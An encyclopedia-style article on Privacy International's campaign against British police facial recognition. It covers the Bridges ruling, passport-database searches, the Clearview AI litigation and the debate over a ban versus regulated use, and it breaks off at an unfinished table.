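# Privacy International's campaign against police facial recognition and biometric mass surveillance

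## Privacy International and how British police use facial recognition

Privacy International is a London-based charity, founded in 1990, that campaigns against surveillance by governments and companies. It publishes research, takes legal action and lobbies legislators and regulators, often with other organisations. Its work on facial recognition includes a survey of British MPs and a joint open letter in which 31 groups asked Parliament to ban police and private companies from using live facial recognition.

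Facial recognition software estimates whether two pictures show the same person. British police use it to look for wanted or missing people in crowds, to identify people in CCTV footage, and to identify people whom officers have stopped. Privacy International, a charity, objects most strongly to the scanning of crowds and wants the law to prohibit it. The charity's *UK MPs Asleep at the Wheel* describes this scanning as mass surveillance because the cameras take biometric data (bodily measurements that can identify a person) from people without their consent and often without their knowledge. The police and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, value crowd scanning as a quick way to find people wanted for serious crimes.

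### From a face to an alert

The Court of Appeal explained how police use facial recognition in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a challenge to the technology's use in Cardiff. Before a deployment, officers compile a watchlist of face images, mostly photographs taken in custody. Software measures the facial features in each image and expresses them as numbers, which form a template. During the deployment, a camera films people as they pass. The software detects each face in the footage, makes a template of it, and compares that template with those from the watchlist.

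Each comparison produces a similarity score. Two photographs of the same person rarely give identical measurements, because the light and angle differ, so the system issues an alert when the score reaches a cut-off called the alert threshold. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.6, a score of 0.62 triggers an alert and a score of 0.58 does not, whether or not the two faces belong to the same person. Lowering the threshold lets the system catch more of the people on the watchlist, but it also produces more false alerts, in which the system matches a passer-by to the wrong person. Raising it has the opposite effect. The manufacturer generally suggests a value, though most systems let the police change it.

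The length of the watchlist also affects the risk of a false alert, since every added face is one more that a stranger might resemble. An error rate therefore means little without both the watchlist size and the threshold. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) gives a worst case of one false alert in 6,000, based on a watchlist of 10,000 images and the threshold the police use.

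When the South Wales system that the judges examined raises an alert, an officer first compares the two images. If the officer agrees that they match, colleagues nearby may approach the person. If there is no match, the system deletes the face image and its template at once, but the force keeps the ordinary CCTV footage for 31 days.

### Live, retrospective and operator-initiated use

Live facial recognition applies this process to everyone who passes a camera, which police usually mount on a marked van. In Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police instead fixed cameras to lampposts and ran 24 operations with them between October 2025 and March 2026. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests. The rate in the title can only refer to the time when the cameras were running, which works out at about 100 hours, and in that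 time they scanned almost half a million faces.

Retrospective facial recognition compares a stored picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, with pictures in a database after the event. The probe image may come from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media. Police forces search the arrest photographs on the Police National Database this way more than 25,000 times a month. A trained operator checks the results by eye, and an investigating officer then reviews any match. South Wales Police used this method on CCTV images, some from a bus, to find Craig Walters, who had followed a woman off the bus and attacked her. Officers arrested him within 48 hours, and he later received a life sentence.

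With operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs someone with a mobile phone to identify them on the spot. South Wales Police and Gwent Police were already using such an app in 2025. In one case, South Wales officers stopped a 15-year-old who they thought was missing and who would not give his name. The app identified him, and they took him to safety.

In February 2026 London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, confirmed under questioning from the Green Party politician Zoë Garbett that the Metropolitan Police would test handheld facial recognition devices. According to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026), the force's website still stated that it did not use the technology. The force planned a six-month trial of around 100 devices, and Hackney Citizen's *Met Police trialling use of handheld facial recognition technology, mayor confirms*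 put the cost at about £763,000. The force did not announce the start until November. Privacy International (2026) reported on 27 November that 100 officers would have facial recognition on their mobile devices for six months. The Metropolitan Police describes them as trained users in frontline and custody roles, who may use the devices to identify a person for a law enforcement purpose or to assess whether a detainee poses a risk.

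Operator-initiated use does not scan whole crowds, but it greatly weakens the freedom people in Britain generally have not to tell a police officer who they are. Big Brother Watch (2026), another campaign group, made this objection when the trial began. It added that black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of all uses in South Wales, against 7% of the population. A comparison with the whole population cannot show whether this large gap arises when officers decide whom to stop or whom to photograph.

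### From trials to sixteen forces

Privacy International says police began using facial recognition in public spaces in 2016. The Metropolitan Police held eight trials between then and 2018. South Wales Police, the national lead on testing, deployed live cameras about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Other forces followed more slowly. Northamptonshire Police, for example, used live recognition over two days at the 2023 British Grand Prix, which drew 450,000 people.

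Government money has since sped up the spread of facial recognition. After the riots of summer 2024, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised wider deployment, and a year later the Home Office supplied ten camera vans to seven forces. In January 2026 it announced 40 more, enough for every force in England and Wales to have at least one. In May the Metropolitan Police first used live facial recognition as part of policing a protest, the "Unite the Kingdom" demonstration in London.

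The Home Office named thirteen police forces that had used or were using live facial recognition by November 2025. The June list in Statewatch's *England* (2026) has fourteen, but it omits Leicestershire and Northamptonshire, which are on the Home Office's list. Together, the two lists include sixteen of the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales. Some of these forces have tried the technology only briefly, so the total is a better measure of its geographical reach than of how often people encounter it.

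Police use of facial recognition is also still rising. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned a first deployment in Bath for 25 November, with equipment from South Wales Police. The British Transport Police announced a further extension on the railways in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*.

Retrospective searching spread earlier and more widely. By 2023 the policing minister had acknowledged that all 43 territorial forces were using it. Privacy International cites 19,827 searches in 2021 and 85,158 in 2022. The Home Office's more recent monthly figure amounts to about 300,000 a year, though the two sources may not measure the same thing.

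### The law the police rely on

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police facial recognition. The police rely on their general power to prevent and detect crime under common law, which is law developed by judges. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 covers the custody photographs they use to compile watchlists.

Several general laws limit how police may use facial recognition. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, police may process biometric data to identify people only where this is strictly necessary for law enforcement. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider whether their policies might discriminate. The Human Rights Act 1998 incorporates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life. Any interference with that right must be in accordance with the law, meaning that it rests on accessible, foreseeable rules that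 limit official discretion. It must also be proportionate, meaning that its aim justifies it and that it goes no further than the aim requires.

Below the statutes, police have the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, national guidance from the College of Policing (the professional body for police in England and Wales) and each force's own policies. Chief officers must take the Code into account, but breaching it does not in itself make anyone liable in court.

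*Police use of facial recognition technology*, a guide by the human rights organisation Liberty, describes the law much as the Home Office does. Campaigners and the Home Office disagree over whether that law is adequate. Privacy International calls it a patchwork that the police wrongly treat as sufficient. The Home Office maintains that a legal basis exists but concedes that the framework is "complicated, inflexible and difficult to understand". Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised new legislation and an independent watchdog.

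### *Bridges v South Wales Police*

The courts have tested this framework most directly in a case brought by Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, with Liberty's support. Privacy International was not a party. In *Police use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, the barrister Hugh Tomlinson (2020) called the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

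Bridges complained of two deployments. On 21 December 2017 he was within about ten feet of a police van on Queen Street, a busy shopping street, and saw no sign that it carried facial recognition. The police were looking for one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants, and 536 other suspects. The system produced ten possible matches, eight of which were correct, and officers made two arrests.

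On 27 March 2018 Bridges joined a protest outside a defence exhibition at the Motorpoint Arena. The cameras there correctly matched one woman, who had made a false bomb report at the previous year's event, and made no false matches. The police took no further action. South Wales Police could not check whether its cameras had captured Bridges on either day, but accepted for the purposes of the case that they had.

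A two-judge Divisional Court of the High Court dismissed his claim in September 2019. On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously allowed his appeal on three of five grounds.

The most important of the three was discretion. Everyone now agreed that the police had the power to use the cameras, but they disputed whether published rules confined that power tightly enough. The judges declined to treat live recognition like ordinary photography or CCTV because it was new, processed sensitive data automatically, and captured many people in whom the police had no interest. They found that the rules did not adequately limit who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could be used. One police document allowed the inclusion of people "where intelligence is required", which could have covered anyone of interest to the force. On location, the force's lawyer could point only to a description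 of the kinds of event where it had tried the system so far. The interference with Bridges's privacy was therefore not in accordance with the law.

The judges in *Bridges* accepted that a police force's own policies can count as law for this purpose if the force publishes them. They did not require a dedicated Act of Parliament, and they left open whether the missing rules should be national or local.

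The second failing was in the data protection impact assessment, in which an organisation must analyse the risks to people whose data it handles. The judges thought some criticisms of the assessment were unjustified, and noted that it openly discussed privacy and the scanning of large crowds. It fell short because it assumed that the deployments complied with Article 8. The court had decided that they did not, so the assessment had not dealt properly with the risks that came from excessive discretion.

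Third, the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to think about discrimination in advance under the Equality Act. It had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was less accurate for women or for people from ethnic minorities. Privacy International summarises this as a failure to conduct an equality impact assessment, which is not quite right, since South Wales Police had completed one in April 2017.

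The manufacturer would not release details of the faces on which it had trained the system. An officer had instead reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and saw no sign of bias. But he could not compare error rates between groups, because he could not know the sex or ethnicity of everyone who had passed the cameras without setting off an alert. An officer also checked every match, but this did not help the force's case because people misidentify strangers too. The court made no finding that the software was biased.

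Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges had already found the deployments unlawful and did not need to decide the point, but they did so because they had heard full argument on it. They held that the benefits were potentially great and the effect on Bridges negligible, as the system would have deleted his data almost immediately without any officer seeing it. His lawyers argued that the court should weigh the effect on everybody scanned, but the judges held that a slight intrusion does not become a grave one just because many people experience it.

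This is the most damaging passage in the judgment for a campaign against mass surveillance, and Privacy International's account of the case omits it. The passage has limits, because the judges were considering one man's complaint about two deployments, and they accepted that a challenge to a general policy might require an assessment of its effect on everyone. The fifth ground, which also failed, concerned a policy document required by an Act that was not yet in force on the date of either deployment.

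The Court of Appeal's *Order* (2020) made declarations but awarded no damages and granted no injunction against further use. The declarations covered South Wales Police's use of facial recognition "on an ongoing basis" as well as two pilot deployments, so the Home Office understates the ruling when it now describes it as one about the pilots. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020), the force did not seek to appeal. The College of Policing later issued national guidance on when forces may use live facial recognition and which categories of people they may look for, and South Wales Police continued to use the technology.

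## Privacy International's reports, letters and legal action on police facial recognition

Privacy International has done most of its work on facial recognition through reports, letters and lobbying. Its legal work has dealt with large photograph databases rather than cameras in the street. Liberty ran the *Bridges* case, which concerned such cameras. Privacy International and Big Brother Watch are challenging police searches of passport and immigration photographs. Privacy International has also intervened in a case about Clearview AI, an American company that copies photographs of faces from the internet.

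### Guides and reports on protest

In July 2021 the charity published *Free to Protest*, a set of short guides for people who attend or organise demonstrations in the UK. The guides explain which surveillance tools the police have and how protesters can make themselves harder to identify. That October, Privacy International (2021) told a webinar held by the barristers at Garden Court Chambers that the guides do not give legal advice. It was then working with partners on versions for other countries, including Colombia, Palestine and Mexico.

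Biometric Update's *Police surveillance, biometric data collection threatening right to protest* reported the launch. In the same article, the director of identity for Asia Pacific at Unisys, a technology company, denied that police use of biometrics amounts to mass surveillance and called it an update to old-fashioned policing.

The charity was also drafting principles on the legal safeguards that should govern state surveillance of protests. In November 2022 it published *Restraining Protest Surveillance*, a report on when such surveillance should become unlawful.

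Privacy International's next report, *Protest Surveillance into Courts* (2024), covers the use of these recordings in criminal trials. Its cover is dated December 2024, but the charity released it in January 2025. According to the key findings, prosecutors in parts of Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas are using information from protest surveillance as evidence against activists and protesters. The authorities often gather this information in secret, and do not disclose how they collected it, who has seen it or with whom they shared it. The findings describe how widely the practice has spread but do not measure how common it is in any one country.

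The legal argument is that a breach of privacy at the protest can later lead to an unfair trial, because defendants cannot contest evidence if they do not know where it came from. For example, if software picked a defendant out of a crowd, the defence would want to know which probe image the operator used, what the match threshold was and who else the search returned.

In April 2025, Caroline Wilson Palow and Jonah Mendelsohn, two of the charity's lawyers, proposed that courts accept such data only if the authorities obtained it lawfully and the defence can examine it fully. That would be stricter than the present rule in England and Wales, where judges may admit evidence that police obtained unlawfully but can exclude it if it would make the proceedings unfair.

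In November 2025, Privacy International (2025) sent evidence on the subject to the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of peaceful assembly and of association, an independent expert who was preparing a report on digital and AI-assisted surveillance. The report was to cover "chilling effects", where people stay away from protests or groups because they fear the authorities are watching.

### Open letters

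The letter from 31 organisations came out in August 2021, a year after the *Bridges* judgment. Statewatch (2021), which signed it, says Privacy International coordinated it, while Liberty's *Human Rights coalition calls for immediate ban on facial recognition* (2021) says Liberty and Privacy International coordinated it together.

The letter responded to draft national guidance on live facial recognition. The College of Policing had consulted on the draft between 17 May and 27 June, and Privacy International, Liberty, Big Brother Watch, Open Rights Group and Defend Digital Me had already opposed it in a joint submission. According to Privacy International's *PI and 30 CSOs unite against use of live facial recognition technology*, the organisers then sent the open letter to four parliamentary committees, including the Home Affairs Committee and the Joint Committee on Human Rights.

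The College presented its draft as correcting the faults that the judges had found in *Bridges*, but the signatories replied that it entrenched those faults. Their best evidence was that the draft, as they read it, still did not stop police from putting people on a watchlist to gather intelligence. If they were right, the College had left open one of the gaps that made the Cardiff deployments unlawful.

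They also objected that police could take watchlist pictures from social media or third parties, and could search for crime victims and witnesses. The judgment gives these complaints less support. The judges wanted published rules to define who could be put on a watchlist, and a rule that lists victims and witnesses as categories does so, even if broadly. Whether police should search for these people at all is a question of proportionality, and Bridges lost on that ground.

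The signatories also complained that the police and the Home Office had bypassed Parliament. *Bridges* did not require an Act of Parliament, so this was an argument about democracy more than about compliance with the ruling. They thought MPs and peers should decide on a technology that so alters the balance of power between citizens and the state. They wanted Parliament to ban it completely in public spaces, for private companies as well as the police, because they believed no regulation would be sufficient. They cited the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in support, but in 2019 that committee had asked only for a suspension until a legislative framework was in place.

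*The Daily Telegraph* had reported that the College had already published the guidance, during the parliamentary recess and without an announcement. The College first responded that it had issued nothing on facial recognition and was still consulting, according to Police Professional's *Civil liberties groups demand ban on facial recognition technology* (2021). The confusion may have come partly from proposed changes to the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, which the surveillance camera commissioner had published separately, as Computer Weekly explained.

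The letter did not lead to a ban, and the College later issued its guidance. Police forces stopped live deployments for nearly two years, but Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* dates the pause from the *Bridges* judgment, which preceded the letter. Retrospective searches of the Police National Database, which numbered only 3,360 in 2014, continued throughout the pause.

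Privacy International has also signed letters that it did not lead. In April 2023 it joined Big Brother Watch, Liberty and around 50 MPs and peers in signing a letter that condemned the use of live facial recognition in shops owned by Frasers Group, which include Sports Direct and House of Fraser. It wrote on its own to the Southern Co-op supermarket chain to ask why the chain was trying out cameras from Facewatch, which supplies facial recognition to retailers.

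In August 2024 Privacy International's executive director, Gus Hosein, and many other campaigners wrote to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, about the expansion of facial recognition he had promised after that summer's riots. Amnesty International, Open Rights Group and StopWatch, which campaigns on stop and search, also signed Article 19's *Joint letter to Keir Starmer re expansion of facial recognition technology* (2024). The letter cited *Bridges* and a BBC report about someone facial recognition had wrongly identified as a shoplifter. The government went ahead with the expansion.

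### The survey of MPs and "The End of Privacy in Public"

In June 2023 YouGov polled 114 MPs for Privacy International, which published the results that November. Seventy per cent did not know whether facial recognition had been used in public spaces in their constituency. A quarter wrongly believed that the UK had a specific law on the technology, and about a third did not know whether it did. The charity's report gives the combined share of these last two groups as almost 60%, and the page for its follow-up campaign, *The End of Privacy in Public*, gives the more exact figure of 56%.

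The charity describes the 114 MPs as a random sample, with members from across the parties and from all the devolved nations. If it was random, the 70% figure has a margin of error of 7.6 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, corrected because the sample included more than a sixth of the 650 MPs. So between 62% and 78% of all MPs probably did not know about the use of facial recognition in their own constituency.

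The 56% figure has a margin of error of slightly over 8 points, so the true share could have been as low as 48%. The charity's press release, *Revealed* (2023), stated that most MPs did not know there was no specific law. These numbers make that claim likely but not certain.

Neither margin accounts for MPs who chose not to answer. If those who took part were more interested in the subject than their colleagues, or less busy, the results could be off by more than either margin.

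It is also unclear how much an MP should have known. Only a few police forces had used live facial recognition by mid-2023, and an MP who counted shops as public spaces could hardly have ruled out its use on private cameras in the constituency. "Don't know" may have been the accurate answer for many MPs. The survey did not establish in how many of these constituencies facial recognition had been used, and the published results do not cover how MPs would vote on a ban.

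The question on human rights measured opinion more than knowledge, because campaigners and the police disagree about whether and when facial recognition violates rights. Just over a third of the MPs thought that the technology threatened human rights, almost half thought that it did not, and about a fifth did not know. Privacy International added the last two groups together and reported that 65% were wrong or unaware. About half the members of the House of Commons were replaced at the July 2024 general election, after the survey.

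"The End of Privacy in Public" began on the day the charity published the results. It asked the public to write to their MPs, demanding that they find out whether facial recognition was in use locally. The charity has since rewritten the template letter. In *The End of Privacy in Public Action*, constituents urge their MP to press the Home Office for an urgent moratorium on facial recognition, including searches of passport and immigration photographs. This demand is weaker than the one in 2021 because a moratorium is only a suspension, but it is also broader because the 2021 letter covered only live facial recognition.

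Supporters can copy the charity into their emails so that it can track which MPs have heard from constituents. It has not published any totals on the campaign's pages.

### Passport and immigration photographs

Journalists uncovered the passport searches before Privacy International took them up. In early 2024, Wilding and Hymas reported in *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database* that the practice went back to at least 2019. Home Office figures showed 391 searches over five years, most of them in 2023. The Metropolitan Police accounted for almost a third of the searches in the first nine months of 2023. Officers sent requests to the Passport Office instead of searching the database themselves, and the office authorised the requests case by case.

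In August 2025 Big Brother Watch and Privacy International released newer figures, which Big Brother Watch had obtained through freedom of information requests. Privacy International's *Revealed* reports that passport searches by 31 forces rose from 2 in 2020 to 417 in 2023. Searches of the immigration database rose from 16 in 2023 to 102 in 2024.

The charity wrote that the passport searches had "skyrocketed", which is fair for the period up to 2023, but growth then slowed. The 377 passport searches between January and October 2024 equal an annual rate of about 450, and the 34 immigration searches up to mid-May 2025 equal a rate of about 90. Both are a tiny fraction of the number of searches police make of the Police National Database.

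The campaigners' stronger objection is that a single search may compare a suspect's face with those of tens of millions of people who have never come to police attention and who supplied their photographs so they could travel or live in the UK. The passport database holds about 58 million searchable photographs and the immigration database about 92 million, from visas, other immigration records and the scheme for EU citizens settled in the UK. The total of 150 million is of photographs, not people, and Wilding and Hymas gave the number of British passport holders as 46 million.

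Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, and Nuno Guerreiro de Sousa, a technologist at Privacy International, sent the Home Office and the Metropolitan Police letters before action, which set out a claim and give the other side a chance to respond before it goes to court. They argue that the searches breach the right to privacy because they have no clear legal basis. No public policy meaningfully limited the searches, and officers did not need reasonable grounds to suspect that the person in the picture had committed a crime. A similar argument about officers' discretion succeeded in *Bridges*.

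Privacy International also relies on *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the retention of DNA from people who were arrested but not convicted. The charity believes the judgment effectively rules out a national biometric database without a specific legal framework. This interpretation goes further than the decision, which was based on the blanket and indefinite retention of suspects' records. A court would have to decide whether the same reasoning applies to photographs that people gave the government for another purpose.

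The Home Office replied in legal correspondence that it was working on a policy, and published one on 15 September 2025. Its *Facial image search requests caseworker guidance* (2025) requires staff to be satisfied that each search has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. In January 2026 the Home Office minister Sarah Jones told Parliament that passport photographs were not going into databases for live facial recognition. She said the Passport Office could run retrospective searches for the police in serious cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Passports* (2026).

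Publication weakened the complaint that the searches had no public rules, but did not settle whether the rules are tight enough. The Home Office's *Handling facial image search requests from law enforcement organisations* (2026), the second version of the guidance, describes the subject of a search as someone the police body "considers to be of interest". Similar wording troubled the court in *Bridges*, although here a Home Office caseworker must also apply the tests of necessity and proportionality.

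The restriction to serious cases is also government policy, which ministers can change. In October 2023 Chris Philp, then policing minister, wanted officers to use passport photographs for burglary, theft and shoplifting. The Home Office has since denied that they do.

The use of these databases has become more routine. Since April 2026, immigration officials have been able to give police the name, date of birth and sex marker of a person whose picture matches. In August, the Home Office (2026) issued separate guidance for its own operational teams, which can also request searches.

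Big Brother Watch's *Your passport photo = police mugshot* (2025) said that the two groups were "set to pursue" legal action. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that they had filed a claim, and no judge had ruled on the searches.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI collects photographs of faces from social media and other websites and sells searches of the resulting database to law enforcement agencies outside the UK, so the case does not concern searches by British police. It will help decide whether a foreign company can avoid British data protection law because its customers are foreign states.

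Privacy International complained about Clearview to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, in 2021. In May 2022 the regulator fined the company £7,552,800 and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the regulator had no power to do either. The tribunal accepted that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) could apply geographically to Clearview's activities, but held that they fell outside its subject matter, according to 11KBW (2025), a barristers' chambers with members on both sides of the case.

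The regulator took the case to the Upper Tribunal, and in April 2025 Privacy International obtained permission to intervene, which allowed it to put arguments to the court without being a party. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), decided on 6 October, the Upper Tribunal reversed the earlier decision. According to Privacy International's *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR*, the judges agreed with the regulator and the charity that serving foreign police forces did not exempt the company from the GDPR. The charity's solicitor called the intervention influential.

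Clearview then went to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case between 19 and 21 October 2026. The GDPR applies to a company based abroad if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's position that its technology does not monitor behaviour, and that an order to delete data could end its business.

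Rijo (2026) explains in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* that Clearview's appeal fails if the judges find that the company itself monitors people. If they find that only its customers do, they must decide whether Clearview's work relates to that monitoring and, if so, whether it is exempt because the customers are foreign states. Privacy International concentrated on the exemption, arguing that governments can claim immunity for what they do, but a private company cannot claim it because its clients are governments.

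The Court of Appeal had not yet ruled in early December 2026. Even if the regulator wins, the lower tribunal must decide whether Clearview broke the law, since the rulings so far have concerned only whether the law applies. Regulators in France, Italy, Austria and Greece have found that Clearview broke the law and fined it a total of €65.2 million. Privacy International understands that Clearview has paid none of it.

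## The case for a ban, the case for regulated use, and the evidence

In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting the public on a law for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. In *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, ministers said they wanted the police to "properly harness the power of this technology" while keeping public confidence. Privacy International (2026) replied in February that the law should prohibit live facial recognition and allow other uses only under strict conditions. It also said the Home Office had undermined the consultation by announcing the extra camera vans while it was still open.

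### Why Privacy International thinks live use can never be proportionate

Privacy International first argues that scanning a crowd is indiscriminate because it takes in everyone who passes. The police call the technology targeted because they are looking for particular people. Both descriptions are accurate, but Privacy International gives more weight to the people the police are not looking for. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces, and the force made 962 arrests.

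The next premise is that less intrusive methods may achieve the same aim, so the police should first ask whether they need facial recognition at all. This is the least supported part of the submission, which names no other method that would have found the same people. In some cases other methods had failed, or the police had stopped trying them. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that cameras at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival picked out a man whom the courts had wanted for almost ten years for harassing a woman.

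Privacy International also argues that people may avoid protests if they expect the police to identify them. It relies on *Glukhin v Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in July 2023. Glukhin had demonstrated alone in the Moscow underground. The police collected pictures of him from social media and CCTV, and several days later used live facial recognition to find and arrest him there. The court unanimously found that Russia violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression. The ruling is a good precedent against using facial recognition to track down peaceful protesters, but it gives less support to a ban on using it to look for suspected robbers on a shopping street.

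Some testimony indicates that British deployments deter people from protesting. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, record that Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch stayed away from a demonstration at the King's coronation because the police had announced they would use facial recognition. This is one campaigner's account, so it does not show how often people stay away for this reason.

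The last premise is that errors affect some groups, particularly black people, more than others. Privacy International concludes that live facial recognition in public spaces can never be proportionate.

These premises support strict limits more easily than a complete ban. If the police put cameras at a railway station for an hour to look for a kidnapped child, they would scan everyone, but many people would think the aim justified it. Privacy International accepts the search for abduction victims as a proper purpose for other kinds of facial recognition. A complete ban needs the further argument that scanning a crowd is wrong whatever the purpose, or that the police will not limit themselves to such cases once they have the equipment. The submission has some evidence for the second argument. Police watchlists grew from about 6,500 people in 2020–22 to more than 16,000 in 2025, and Liberty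 Investigates found hundreds of children on them, some as young as 12.

*Bridges* is also an obstacle for the charity, because the Court of Appeal refused to treat many slight intrusions as a single serious one, though Parliament is free to take a different view.

### What it would prohibit, and its conditions for the rest

Privacy International wants Parliament to ban live and operator-initiated facial recognition, along with inferential technology, which is meant to detect emotions or intentions from people's faces and behaviour. It regards emotion recognition as scientifically flawed. It also expects officers to use handheld facial recognition devices disproportionately on ethnic minorities, as they do with stop and search, and doubts that an officer in the street could get a judge's approval first.

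The police could not use any kind of facial recognition to identify protesters, journalists, journalists' sources or whistleblowers. They also could not use it to identify people in or around polling stations, or to sort people by protected characteristics such as race.

That leaves mainly retrospective searches, which the charity would allow for three purposes:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
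- preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety
- identifying suspects in serious crimes that the law would list

It took these purposes from the exceptions in the EU AI Act. A judge or judicial commissioner would have to approve each search in advance. In an emergency, a senior officer from outside the investigation could approve it, and the police would have to apply to the judge within 48 hours.

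This would require judges to consider over 800 requests a day at the present rate of retrospective searches of the Police National Database. The restriction to serious crimes would reduce that number, but the submission gives no estimate of the reduction.

The police could not search private databases such as Clearview's. They could search government databases, including passport photographs, only if the law authorised it. Forces would publish how many searches they ran, how many led to arrests and how many misidentified someone. Anyone arrested with the help of facial recognition could see the probe image and the match score, and would receive details of the software, including its source code and training data. An independent body would investigate complaints and impose penalties. It would not approve searches, so that it would not have to review its own decisions.

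Privacy International wants the law to name each technology it covers, so that ministers would have to go back to Parliament for a debate before adding a new one. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, prefers a technology-neutral law that covers tools by what they do, such as identifying or profiling people. Such a law would be harder to evade with a new product.

In June 2026 digital rights groups wrote jointly to the Home Office about the human rights protections they considered the minimum for the new law. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported the letter, but whether Privacy International signed it is unconfirmed. The charity's own submission goes further than minimum protections by proposing a complete ban on live use.

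### The government's case for regulated use

Ministers base their case for police facial recognition on its results. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, calls it the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. The Home Office says police used it at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival to stop 86 registered sex offenders, and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or registration rules. The government accepts that the technology interferes with rights, but thinks clear rules and independent oversight can keep that interference proportionate.

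The consultation closed on 12 February 2026, and the government published its plan on 4 November in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). Under the plan, a new Act would give the police and other public bodies specific powers and duties. Use of facial recognition would have to be proportionate and intelligence-led, and officers would need to believe that someone they were looking for might be in the area. The last condition may exclude very little, because with more than 15,000 people on a watchlist, one of them could be in almost any busy part of London.

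A new watchdog would take over the work of existing oversight bodies. It would monitor police forces and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop one from using facial recognition. All systems would need independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. The government would also write a statutory code of practice for the police and a separate code for businesses. Its announcement does not mention approval by a judge.

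Several official bodies think the police should have the technology under better rules. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supported responsible use if it is lawful, proportionate and transparent. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation agreed in the *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) that the present law gives neither the police nor the public enough confidence.

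William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, is more critical of the technology but also backs the plan. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he wrote that live facial recognition conflicts directly with fundamental rights, but that the proposed framework could protect those rights while letting the police use the technology lawfully. He had seen practice differ between forces and hoped national standards would reduce the differences.

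Webster's unanswered questions cover most of what would determine how strict the law is. He asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which only in the code, how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and who would decide whether a particular use was effective and acceptable. He also asked whether the watchdog would have enough money and staff. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to introduce the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the framework.

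### Arrests and crime

The 962 arrests in the Metropolitan Police's 2025 report amount to about one for every 3,270 faces scanned. The courts had issued warrants for 549 of the people arrested, and the police suspected another 347 of an offence. More than a quarter of the arrests involved violence against women and girls. Privacy International stresses that many of the 347 were suspected of lesser offences such as theft and criminal damage.

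The Croydon pilot had a slightly higher arrest rate. It led to 173 arrests, and SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras, which is about one arrest for every 2,700 people.

The cameras have achieved much less in other places. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that a trial by London's railway police scanned more than 500,000 faces, cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests. At the Metropolitan Police's rate, scanning that many faces would have produced about 150 arrests.

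These ratios of people scanned to arrests help in judging proportionality. The police would have caught some of those arrested without the cameras, so the ratios do not measure how many arrests the cameras added.

The Home Office claims a larger benefit in Croydon, citing police figures in which overall crime fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. If the cameras caused these falls, they did far more good than can be judged from the arrest figures.

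The comparison cannot show that the cameras reduced crime. It compares Croydon only with its own figures from a year earlier, not with a similar area without cameras, so a general fall in crime across London could have produced the same result. Officers worked alongside the cameras, and their presence alone may have deterred people. If the police chose the area because crime had been unusually high, some of the fall may have been a return to normal.

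The cameras also ran for only about 100 hours in six months, or just over 2% of the time. Most of any effect would have had to come from taking offenders off the streets or from deterrence that lasted after the officers left, both of which are possible. A fair test would pair similar areas, randomly assign cameras to one area in each pair, and send equal numbers of officers to both.

### Why most alerts can be false when few faces trigger one

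Campaigners often say that 96% of matches in the Metropolitan Police's trials between 2016 and 2018 were false. The force now gives a false alert rate of 0.0003%. The software and settings have changed, but much of the difference arises because the first figure is a share of alerts and the second is a share of all faces scanned.

The Home Office's worst case of one false alert in 6,000 faces matches a result from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. The laboratory tested the force's software in 2023 on footage from real deployments, using an alert threshold of 0.6. The false alert rate was one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 and one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000.

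Suppose software with the first of these rates scans 100,000 people and recognises 80% of those who are on the watchlist. The number of false alerts is about 17 whether the crowd contains many wanted people or hardly any:

| | 5 wanted people in the crowd | 100 wanted people in the crowd |
|---|---|---|
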